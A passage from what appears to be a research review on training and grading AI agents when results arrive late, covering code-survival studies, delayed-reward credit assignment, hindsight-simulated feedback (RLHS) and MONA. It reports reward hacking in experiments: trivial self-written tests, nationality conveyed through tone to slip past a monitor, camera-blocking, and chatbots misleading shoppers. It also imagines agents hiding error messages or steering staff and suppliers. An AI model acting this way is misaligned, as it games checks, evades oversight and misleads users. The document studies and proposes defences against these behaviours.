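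The results were steadier for agents that work under closer human supervision, such as GitHub Copilot. In 42 of 44 comparisons, their code was estimated to last longer than human code, and in 24 the difference was significant. Most of this effect came from Copilot. But these averages are a poor guide to any one project. In one project, people changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human ones, while in another they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones.

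It is harder to tell whether the changes were repairs. Keyword rules, for example, classed an edit that restyled 128 lines of Devin's code as a bug fix because its description began with "fix". Rahman and colleagues found that AI models classified the reasons for changes about as reliably as a second human reader, and much better than keyword rules. After correcting for the models' errors, they found that bug fixes made up about a quarter of the changes to each kind of code (25% for supervised agents, 26% for Devin and 23% for people). Sawada and colleagues also relied on automatic classification, so this result makes their finding that agents' files needed fewer bug fixes less certain.

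These studies conflict less than they first seem to. Patel and colleagues measured whether the next change succeeded, while the other two groups measured how often or how soon people made changes. Code that is hard to change can also be rarely changed, and the difficulty may be why developers leave it alone. The results also depend on which agents are studied. When Rahman and colleagues applied a method like that of Sawada and colleagues to their own data, files from supervised agents received fewer changes per month than human files (0.10 against 0.14), but Devin's files received slightly more (0.16). CodeThread is the best model for the shop to follow, because it counts failures and compares two versions under the same conditions.

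### Finding the cause of a late failure

The shop can find the cause of most late failures if it prepares before the deadline. It should first write down what it will measure, when, and what counts as a failure. Suppose the small supplier sends one of every 20 files, and the import misreads all of that supplier's files. The import scores 95% if every file counts equally, but 90% if each of the ten suppliers counts equally. Either measure is defensible, but a shop that chooses between them after seeing the results can make the same import pass or fail a 92% standard.

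After looking at their results, Rahman and colleagues noticed that people seemed to change Devin's code sooner than human code in the first week (hazard ratio 1.72, p = 0.007). They then split the projects randomly into two halves, used one half to choose an early period, and tested for the effect in that period on the other half. They repeated this process five times, and the effect did not reappear in any of the tests.

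The shop should also store the import exactly as the contractor delivered it, along with that day's files and the versions of any libraries it uses, and log every later edit with its date and author. It also needs a comparison group, ideally several repairs of similar imports that passed Friday's tests equally well and that a reviewer has judged sound. If there are no similar jobs, the shop could pay for one careful repair as a reference, although a single repair may fail by chance.

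When the import fails, the shop reruns the stored version several times, first with the old files and libraries and then with the current ones. It also runs the comparison repairs under the current conditions.

| Stored version, old conditions | Stored version, current conditions | Comparison repairs, current conditions | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | pass | a later edit or a passing accident |
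| passes | fails | mostly pass | fragile work that decayed |
| passes | fails | mostly fail | a change that breaks careful work too |
| passes some runs, fails others | passes some runs, fails others | pass | a fault that was there from the start and appears at random |
| passes the old tests, fails a new case | fails the new case | pass | narrow work |

If the stored version passes under both conditions, the shop should also run the current version. If the current version fails repeatedly, an edit broke it, and the shop can find out which one by undoing the logged edits one at a time. The contractor may still share the blame if the original was unusually easy to break. To check this, the shop can make the same edit to a comparison repair, much as Patel and colleagues asked an agent to make the same change to two versions of the code. If the edit works there, the original probably had a weakness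 that only the edit exposed.

One rerun is not enough to rule out a fault that appears at random. If the fault occurs in one run out of ten, the shop needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The shop also can't always restore the old conditions. Stored files will reproduce a problem with date formats, but not a fault in a supplier's server that the supplier has since repaired. In such cases the shop can record the cause as unknown and leave the result out of its judgement of the contractor. It should still count how often this happens with each contractor, because a contractor who benefits when failures go unexplained has a reason to make them hard to explain.

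## Training on results that arrive late

The shop can ignore one unexplained failure when it judges a contractor. A developer who trains a model on thousands of late results can't investigate them all, so accidents, later edits and changed conditions will make some of the rewards wrong. The results also arrive weeks after the model did the work, and each is a single number for a long series of actions.

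### How many late grades show a difference

Suppose a developer wants to find out from late grades whether careful repairs pass more often than hard-coded ones. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With pass rates near one half, the number of repairs of each kind that this requires is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / D² = 3.92 / D².

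The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions, and 0.25 is the variance of a pass-or-fail result when half of the repairs pass. The developer needs about 25 repairs of each kind if D is 0.4, and about 390 if D is 0.1.

Errors in the record raise these numbers. Suppose 20% of late outcomes are recorded as their opposite. Repairs that really pass 70% of the time then appear to pass 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, and repairs that really pass 30% of the time appear to pass 38%. D shrinks to 0.6 times its true value, from 0.4 to 0.24, and the number of repairs rises from 25 to 68. If the true D is 0.1, the number rises from 390 to about 1,090.

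For a model in training, the difference in reward can be much smaller than D. In the earlier example, where the model had to pass both on Friday and later, careful repairs earned the reward in 54% of attempts and hard-coded ones in 47.5%, even though D was 0.4. Detecting that 6.5 percentage point gap would take about 930 attempts of each kind.

Each training update moves the model a little based on the grades available, whether or not they show a statistically significant result. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how random errors in the grades affect this process. It divides solutions into good and bad, and defines J, the equivalent of D, as a good solution's chance of getting the reward minus a bad solution's chance. In this model, the share of bad solutions falls at a speed proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is above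 zero, errors slow the learning but do not change where it ends. If J is zero, the share of bad solutions does not change systematically, and if J is below zero, bad solutions take over. Cutting J from 0.4 to 0.24 would make learning take about 1.7 times as long, if each batch is large enough to average out random variation.

They tested this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems and adding errors to the grades. Accuracy on other problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In a similar experiment, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best average test score of 0.892 when 5% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones got the wrong grade, and 0.851 when both rates were 40%. With both at 50%, the grades carried no information, yet the best score was 0.781. The model could presumably solve most of the problems before training, so the drop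 from 0.892 to 0.851 is a larger share of the possible gain from training than it looks. Nearly all the figures come from single runs, and they are peak scores, so they don't show any later decline.

Both experiments used random errors, but errors in late outcomes may depend on the kind of work. If the shop's staff edit careful imports more often because the code is easier to follow, and some of those edits break the import, careful work could have the lower recorded pass rate. J would then be negative, and collecting more grades would make training more likely to worsen the model.

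### Grades for an older version of the model

In an eight-week training run with one update a day and a four-week wait for the late check, work from day 1 gets its grade on day 29, so no late grade arrives in the first half of the run. In the second half, each late grade is for a version of the model that is 28 updates old. Late grades change only the versions from the second half, and work by those versions gets its late grades after the run has ended. The developer therefore can't use late grades during the run to find out whether the training is working.

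The developer could wait for each set of grades before updating the model, but eight weeks would then allow only two updates, the second on the last day. Training on Friday's scores in the meantime allows more updates, but they make the model more likely to hard-code its repairs. If each daily update raises the odds of hard-coding by 10%, a model that hard-coded 30% of its repairs on day 1 would hard-code 86% of them by day 29, when the first late grades arrive.

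Those grades are still correct. A careful repair from day 1 that works in week five was a good repair, however the model has changed since. But a standard update needs a sample of the current model's attempts to estimate how to raise that model's average reward. The old batch of 100 attempts contains 30 hard-coded repairs and 70 careful ones, while the current model would produce 86 and 14. The trainer can correct for this with importance weights, which count each hard-coded repair 86/30 = 2.87 times and each careful one 14/70 = 0.2 times.

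The correction restores the right mix but wastes much of the batch. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/249, or about 40, so the 100 old attempts are about as informative as 40 fresh ones.

The loss can be far greater for a language model, which writes in tokens, or short pieces of text. An attempt's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the current version is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the attempt's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 1/23,000. A few attempts with large weights can then determine the whole update.

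In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using attempts up to ten updates old and capping each attempt's weight at 8. The effective sample size fell and then collapsed, the model changed abruptly, and its accuracy dropped sharply. A cap limits the influence of any one attempt but biases the update, and in this run it only postponed the failure.

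Their own method makes each update smaller when the effective sample size is low. If a batch's effective size is a quarter of its nominal size, the step is about half as long. The method also changes the baseline, the reward level with which the trainer compares each attempt, by giving more weight to attempts that would otherwise move the model most. With both changes, training stayed stable on attempts up to 128 updates old. Delay still slows learning, though, because the steps are shorter.

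*COPC* (2026) points out that, even with weighting, the estimated value of an early action still depends on what the old version did afterwards. An old version of the import agent may have opened every supplier's file and then ignored what it read, which would make opening the files look useless. The current version might use what it reads, but the old records can't show this. *COPC* corrects the value estimates as well as the weights, and reports that its gains persist when the attempts are 64 updates old.

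The product of weights grows with the length of the correction, but a short correction may stop before it reaches the reward at the end of the attempt. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrects only the first part of what follows an action and uses the recorded result, uncorrected, for the rest. It reports stable training on attempts 50 updates old.

A lag of 28 updates is thus within the range these methods have handled, but a four-week wait usually means many more than 28 updates. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one update of a small model took about six minutes. At that pace, four weeks allows about 6,500 updates. The full run of 300 updates would take about 31 hours, so the first late grade would arrive long after training had finished.

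The lag in these studies also has a different cause. Attempts go out of date because the trainer keeps updating the model while they are being generated or waiting in a queue, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this lag by giving longer answers longer delays. Its method, which limits the average weight of a group of attempts, did better than the others it was compared with. These studies are fair tests of training on old data, but the grade was ready as soon as the trainer had the finished attempt. None of them shows what happens when a grade depends on real-world results that take a month to arrive.

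### One score for thousands of actions

Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions to repair the import, and only the decision to take the date format from the first line of the file matters. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Every action in an attempt then gets the same credit. If a careful repair passes, training also makes the agent more likely to repeat any needless actions in that attempt, such as listing the same folder twice or renaming a variable.

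Useless actions turn up in failures as often as in successes, so their credit evens out over time, though this may take a great many attempts. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant habits each appear in half of 100 attempts, and half of the attempts succeed. By luck alone, nearly 50 of these habits will appear to change the success rate by 20 percentage points or more, and training will strengthen or weaken them accordingly. Wrongly recorded outcomes add more noise, so the developer needs still more attempts to identify the one useful decision.

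Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed an influential way to divide up a delayed reward. They train a second network on completed episodes to predict, after every step, the final reward. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of passing rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the import agent writes code to read the first line, that step earns 0.4. If the repair then passes, the remaining 0.1 is added at the end to correct for the network's prediction error. The new rewards add up to the original one, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best behaviour is the same under both.

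They compared their method with two standard ones, Monte Carlo learning and Q-learning, on small artificial tasks. Monte Carlo learning averages the total rewards that followed each action. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and passes information about rewards back from later steps to earlier ones. The table shows the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed to solve one of the tasks.

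| Steps between action and reward | Q-learning | Monte Carlo | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,100 | 10,900 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 171,600 | 22,900 | 3,800 |
| 30 | 305,900 | 41,900 | 3,700 |

At the longest delay, 50 steps, Monte Carlo needed 73,200 episodes on average to learn the task, nearly 19 times as many as RUDDER's 3,900. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that RUDDER's advantage over the standard methods appears to grow exponentially with the delay. These averages don't support that, because each additional ten steps of delay multiplied the standard methods' learning time by a smaller factor than the previous ten.

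The results were more modest on 52 Atari video games. Adding RUDDER to a standard method sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20, with the clearest gains on games where rewards came late. The second network took extra time to train and had trouble with very long episodes.

In all of these experiments, the reward came at the end of the episode, and the delay was measured in steps within it. If the outcome comes four weeks after the episode ends, the second network can't learn to predict it until the first outcomes arrive. Its input is also limited to what happened in the episode. It may learn that reading the first line helps, but it can't predict which suppliers will change their formats, so that part of the outcome adds noise to the final correction.

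### Three recent methods for language-model agents

By 2025, researchers were adapting the same idea to language models. In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made updates larger for steps where the model was confident and smaller where it was unsure. In later methods, researchers look for evidence about which steps mattered.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, put the successful outcome of a finished attempt into the model's prompt and measure the probability it then assigns to each of its earlier actions. An action that scores above the attempt's average gets extra credit, which the trainer adds to the ordinary GRPO credit. For the import, the prompt would include the fact that all ten suppliers' dates came out right, and the model should then assign a higher probability to the step that read the first line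 than to a pointless search through old log files. The extra scoring took 8.3% of training time.

They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and on WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. With the method, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 91.4% of the ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% with GRPO. The agent also learned to finish WebShop tasks in fewer steps, about 5.8 instead of 7.8. But the method depends on the model understanding why things work, and Tan and colleagues warn that it may therefore assign credit less precisely in small models.

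*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's judgment of which turns mattered against the results of other attempts. During a long task, the model writes summaries of its work and cites the earlier turns that mattered most. The trainer looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed one does, the trainer gives the turn extra credit. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, the trainer penalizes it more heavily. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the trainer leaves its credit unchanged.

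The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, which asks questions that require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. With the method, a model with 32 billion parameters answered 47.0% correctly, against 41.4% with the best rival method, and one with 8 billion answered 40.6%, against 32.1%. These leads amount to only about five and seven of the test's 83 questions, though they are averages over three training runs. Removing the penalties hurt most, lowering the larger model's score to 34.9%. On two other sets of research questions, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the method led by 4.9 and 4.7 percentage points.

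The third method, which *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls GACA, combines two kinds of credit. One is the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole attempt. The other comes from comparing steps that different attempts took from the same situation, as the earlier method GiGPO does, and crediting those that led to better results. The step comparison is more precise, but often only a few attempts pass through the same situation. GACA weights the two kinds separately for each step, according to how improbable the model's response was. A step of average improbability gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and a step at least twice as improbable gets all of its credit that way.

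On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 96.9% of the tasks, compared with 93.1% with the best fixed mix. When the researchers shuffled the mixing weights among the steps of each attempt, the result fell to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which steps get the precise credit. However, they trained only one model of each size, and the 96.9% comes from the version that scored best on the same 128 tasks they report. The version at the end of training scored 96.1%.

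The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed or questions answered by each of the three methods, by GRPO, and by the strongest competing method that each paper reports.

| Method | Test and model size | GRPO | Strongest rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Hindsight | WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Cited turns | BrowseComp-Plus, 8 billion | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
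| Cited turns | BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |
| Adaptive mix | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Adaptive mix | WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 | 79.3 | 83.6 |

The hindsight method hardly improves on GiGPO, its strongest baseline. The adaptive mix's gains are hard to judge because the baseline figures come from other papers with different settings. GiGPO's own score on ALFWorld rose from 90.8% to 95.6% in a later study with updated software, and that increase is larger than either new method's lead over its strongest baseline on that test. Comparisons within a single paper are better evidence, and they show that dividing the credit sensibly helps.

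None of the three studies tested an outcome that arrived after the episode had ended. The reward depended on whether the agent had completed the task or given the right answer, which the grader could check immediately. The methods divide up a score but don't make it arrive sooner. A developer could apply them to stored attempts when the late grades come in, though some of their rules may work poorly when grades are wrong. If five successful attempts cite the same useful turn, and each late outcome has a 20% chance of being recorded incorrectly, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of the five is recorded as a failure. The turn would then lose its extra credit under the rule in *Self-Credit*.

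### Paying part of the reward at the deadline

A developer who doesn't want to wait a month before giving any reward could give part of the reward on Friday and the rest after the late check. Only the late part counts towards the payoff condition, so if the total payment is 100 and hard-coding saves a contractor 20, the contractor takes care only if the late part is more than 20/D.

| D at the late check | Late part must exceed | Early part must be less than |
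|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.24 | 83 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 100 | nothing left to pay early |

Recording 20% of outcomes wrongly shrinks D from 0.4 to 0.24, which cuts the amount the shop can safely pay on Friday from just under 50 to just under 17.

For the model in training, the early part has to be smaller still. Let w be the share of the reward for passing on Friday, with the rest for passing both on Friday and later. Hard-coded repairs lead by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 on the early part, and careful ones lead by 0.54 − 0.475 = 0.065 on the late part. Training favours careful repairs only if

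(1 − w) × 0.065 > w × 0.35,

which means that w must be below about 16%. At 10%, careful repairs earn an average of 0.546 and hard-coded ones 0.523. At 20%, hard-coded repairs are ahead, with 0.570 against 0.552.

In the eight-week run, even an early share of 16% is too large, because every attempt gets its early reward during the run but only attempts from the first half get their late one. If the model made the same number of attempts each day, the late part would count for half as much in total, and w would have to stay below about 8.5%. The developer could keep the larger early share by extending the run without new attempts until the last grades came in, but this would take another four weeks and require more corrections for old data.

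The early part speeds up learning. Detecting the 35-point gap in Friday's pass rates takes about 20 attempts of each kind, while detecting the 6.5-point gap in the late reward takes about 930. But the strong early signal favours hard-coding, and a developer who plans to reverse that preference later may find few careful repairs left to reward.

Adding the small supplier's file to Friday's hidden tests would reverse the early signal, because every hard-coded repair misreads that file. The early reward would then favour careful repairs from the first day and would no longer have to be small. It would have to be small again if a fragile repair passed the hidden tests more often than a careful one, as an import with a separate fixed format for each supplier could.

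## Frozen copies, simulated outcomes and forecasts in place of waiting

Grading an agent on what happens over the next few weeks gives it a reason to influence those weeks, and the shop may have set its deadline partly to prevent that. An agent that gets its score on Friday and then stops gains nothing from keeping a login to the shop's server. But if its reward depends on how the live import performs in week four, any action whose effects last until then can increase that reward.

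A careful repair has such effects, but so do less welcome actions. Before its episode ends, the agent could install a script that deletes the import's error messages, or add a line to the staff manual telling people to correct odd dates by hand without reporting them. It could also email the small supplier and ask it to write the day first. These actions can raise the agent's reward even if it isn't running in week four and didn't plan any of this.

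*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a criterion from earlier research to identify what a reward gives an agent reason to control. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, the agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward. When the shop grades the live import in week four, the staff, the error log and the suppliers all lie on such paths. If the shop grades on Friday instead, nothing that happens afterwards lies on one.

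### Grading a frozen copy

If the shop freezes the submission, it can test the work on new cases and still remove most of these paths. On Friday it copies the import program and the libraries it uses to a machine that the agent can't reach. Four weeks later it runs the copy on the files that suppliers have sent since then. Those files didn't exist on Friday, so the agent can't have hard-coded their contents. A hard-coded import would fail on the largest supplier's new format and on the small supplier's dates. Neither a patch in week three nor a missing error message would change the grade. OWE-Bench, described in the next section, also freezes submissions.

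The shop has to protect the grading as well as the copy. It should get the correct dates directly from the suppliers, because an agent that could edit the shop's own list of expected dates could still raise its grade. The machine needs to be offline, or the import could download a newer version of itself. The agent could also still raise its grade if the small supplier agreed to write the day first, because the frozen copy would then handle that supplier's new files. To prevent this, the shop could add some files of its own, in formats it picks at random after Friday.

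Grading a frozen copy does not measure upkeep. Suppose the import uses a security certificate that expires in week six. Anyone maintaining the live program would renew it, but the frozen copy will stop working, however well the agent wrote it, unless the shop supplies a new certificate. If the shop wanted an agent to maintain the import for a year, grading Friday's copy would leave out most of the job.

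A frozen copy also has no users, so it can't show how people would respond to the work. If the live import rejects a damaged file, the supplier sends a good one the next morning, but nobody replaces a file that the copy rejects, so a strict import can look worse than it would have been in use. Staff may also come to trust the live import and stop checking dates by hand, so that mistakes they used to catch now reach customers. Results from a frozen copy differ most from live use when the work consists of changing what people do. A chatbot that advises shoppers leaves only a transcript to freeze, and the transcript doesn't show whether the customer was happy with the purchase.

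Freezing doesn't shorten the wait either, so a developer who trains on these grades still faces the problems with late results described in the previous section.

### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. People usually rate the answers when the conversation ends, before they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the outcome and showing it to evaluators before they give their rating.

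The benefit of a chatbot conversation to a customer can be estimated in two ways. The foresight value is the benefit the customer expects after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate world model, meaning any model that predicts what would happen next. Both average the same benefit, but the first uses the customer's beliefs about the facts and the second uses the probabilities the world model assigns to them. The chatbot's claims change the customer's beliefs, but they don't affect the world model's probabilities if the developer keeps the conversation out of its prompt when it works out the facts.

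For example, suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has a 20% chance of having it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot gives the true odds, the customer expects a value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying, so buys nothing and ends up with 0. If the chatbot claims to be nearly certain, the customer believes the chance is 95%, expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and buys. An immediate rating would favour the false claim, by 0.9 to 0. The hindsight value is −0.6 for the false claim and 0 for the honest answer, so a rating based on it does not reward raising false hopes.

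Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The customer chose among three options and had one absolute requirement. Each option had a price and eight features, which could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and now old. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and simulated the outcomes. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 separate test cases.

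With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns whether the item they bought meets the requirement, and with *oracle hindsight* they get the full information. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, they divided the lowest price of any suitable option by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

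The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting. PPO trains the chatbot on new answers it produces as training goes on, while DPO trains it on stored comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

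After PPO with immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have done much better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. Hindsight feedback removed most of this harm, although its average score of 0.18 is only a modest gain over buying nothing. The other two settings, which used Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern.

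Training on shopping conversations also affected how well the models handled facts outside shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise an answer that contains invented facts. On its question-answering part, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 57% before the training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

In a study with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers then decided whether to keep or return the item.

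| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. Participants chose imaginary products to meet a requirement the researchers gave them, in sessions of about five minutes, so real shoppers might have been more careful. There were also only ten shopping scenarios, so the tiny p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility) make the results look more certain than they are. Still, the differences are large, and the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios.

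### What the simulator can get wrong

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues still say that their theoretical result holds even if the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model. With PPO, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, which is not a clear difference given the margins of error. Both values are far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

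This is good evidence that a rough simulator can be useful, but the outcome in these tests was easy to get right, because a list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. To simulate ten weeks of deliveries for the import, a model would have to include a supplier changing its date format. If it never did, hard-coded repairs would pass every simulated week, and training would favour them just as Friday's tests did.

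Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt prevents the chatbot's statements from misleading the simulator, but training can still exploit the simulator's consistent mistakes. For example, if the simulator usually treated unspecified features as present, a chatbot that recommended products with unspecified features would earn high ratings, and training would reinforce those recommendations.

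A simulation that stops too soon can also mislead. Suppose each period's benefit lies between r_min and r_max, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues show that if the simulation covers N periods after the first, the estimated difference in utility between two ways of behaving is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 a week and each week's benefit is between 0 and 1, the most anyone could gain is 10. Stopping after ten weeks leaves an error of up to 3.1, and it takes 28 weeks to bring that maximum below 0.5. The formula covers only what comes after the simulation ends, and assumes that the simulated part is accurate.

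Even when the simulator is right, partial hindsight can't discourage a chatbot from hiding a better option, because the feedback is based only on what the customer finds out. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and said no other model met the requirement. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. The harm was small, since the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, by the researchers' measure.

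The simulated customers seem to have been realistic enough for these tasks. In ten training scenarios, 30 people each used two shopping chatbots and chose the one they preferred. The majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. However, ten matches out of ten could still occur if the true rate of agreement were 75%. The comparison also tested only whether the simulated customer made the same choices as people, not whether simulated outcomes would come true.

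### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose nearly the opposite. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), keeps later outcomes out of the reward altogether. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. MONA credits an action only with

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. But an early action earns nothing extra because a later one scores well.

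The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which getting an undeserved reward takes at least two steps. In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.

Suppose broad tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code passes 60% of the broad tests but all of the trivial ones. The experiment weighted the test-writing score at a tenth of the code score. Ordinary training would credit the test-writing step with 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 for broad tests and 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 for trivial ones, while MONA would credit it with 0.09 in both cases.

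With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting lists, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code did better on the held-out tests. Each result comes from ten training runs. The set-up made hacking somewhat more likely than usual, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and the reward included a penalty for long code.

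In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

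Ordinary training took the model above 0.4, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one Welsh applicant, it wrote approvingly of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote a warning that the applicant had very little money to spare. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The monitor may have contributed little to the evasion, though, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone.

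The third experiment used a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for a neural-network version. The agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. It never did so after MONA, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

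### What MONA gives up, and what it doesn't prevent

In that version of the game, approval came from a perfect forecast, which no real overseer can provide. Heath replaced it with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that rarely achieves anything has little chance to cheat. The training was also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a learned overseer would perform after full training.

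Even with good forecasts, MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer would not have approved it in advance, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA can still improve on its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the value of having an expert take over from there, the trained agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert would. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended it mainly for much more capable ones.

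MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that reads the expected outputs in a test file and hard-codes them, which is close to what the agent did to the import. They advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A programmer could review each change to the import code, but would still have to notice that the date format was a fixed value and predict that it would cause trouble.

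MONA also loses its advantage if approval depends on results. The researchers tried basing approval of each loan summary on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading it. Although training still optimized only one step ahead, the agent learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the signal. Freezing a submission stops the agent from changing it later, but the agent could still influence the frozen decision-maker through the summaries it wrote.

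Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The examples in the table apply them to the import.

| Basis of the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast of finishing the task personally | A programmer judges whether the change would help them complete the repair |
| Overseer's forecast of the agent finishing | The programmer judges whether it would help the agent complete the repair |
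| A stronger forecaster | A panel of experts or a prediction market makes the judgement |
| Simulated outcome, with the overseer finishing | The programmer completes the repair on a test server and checks the dates |
| Simulated outcome, with the agent finishing | The agent completes it on the test server |
| Real outcome | The shop checks the live import in week four |

The last is ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. Liang and colleagues' method comes closest to the fourth, because a simulated customer acts on the advice and the approval depends on what happens next.

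### When to trust outcomes and when to trust forecasts

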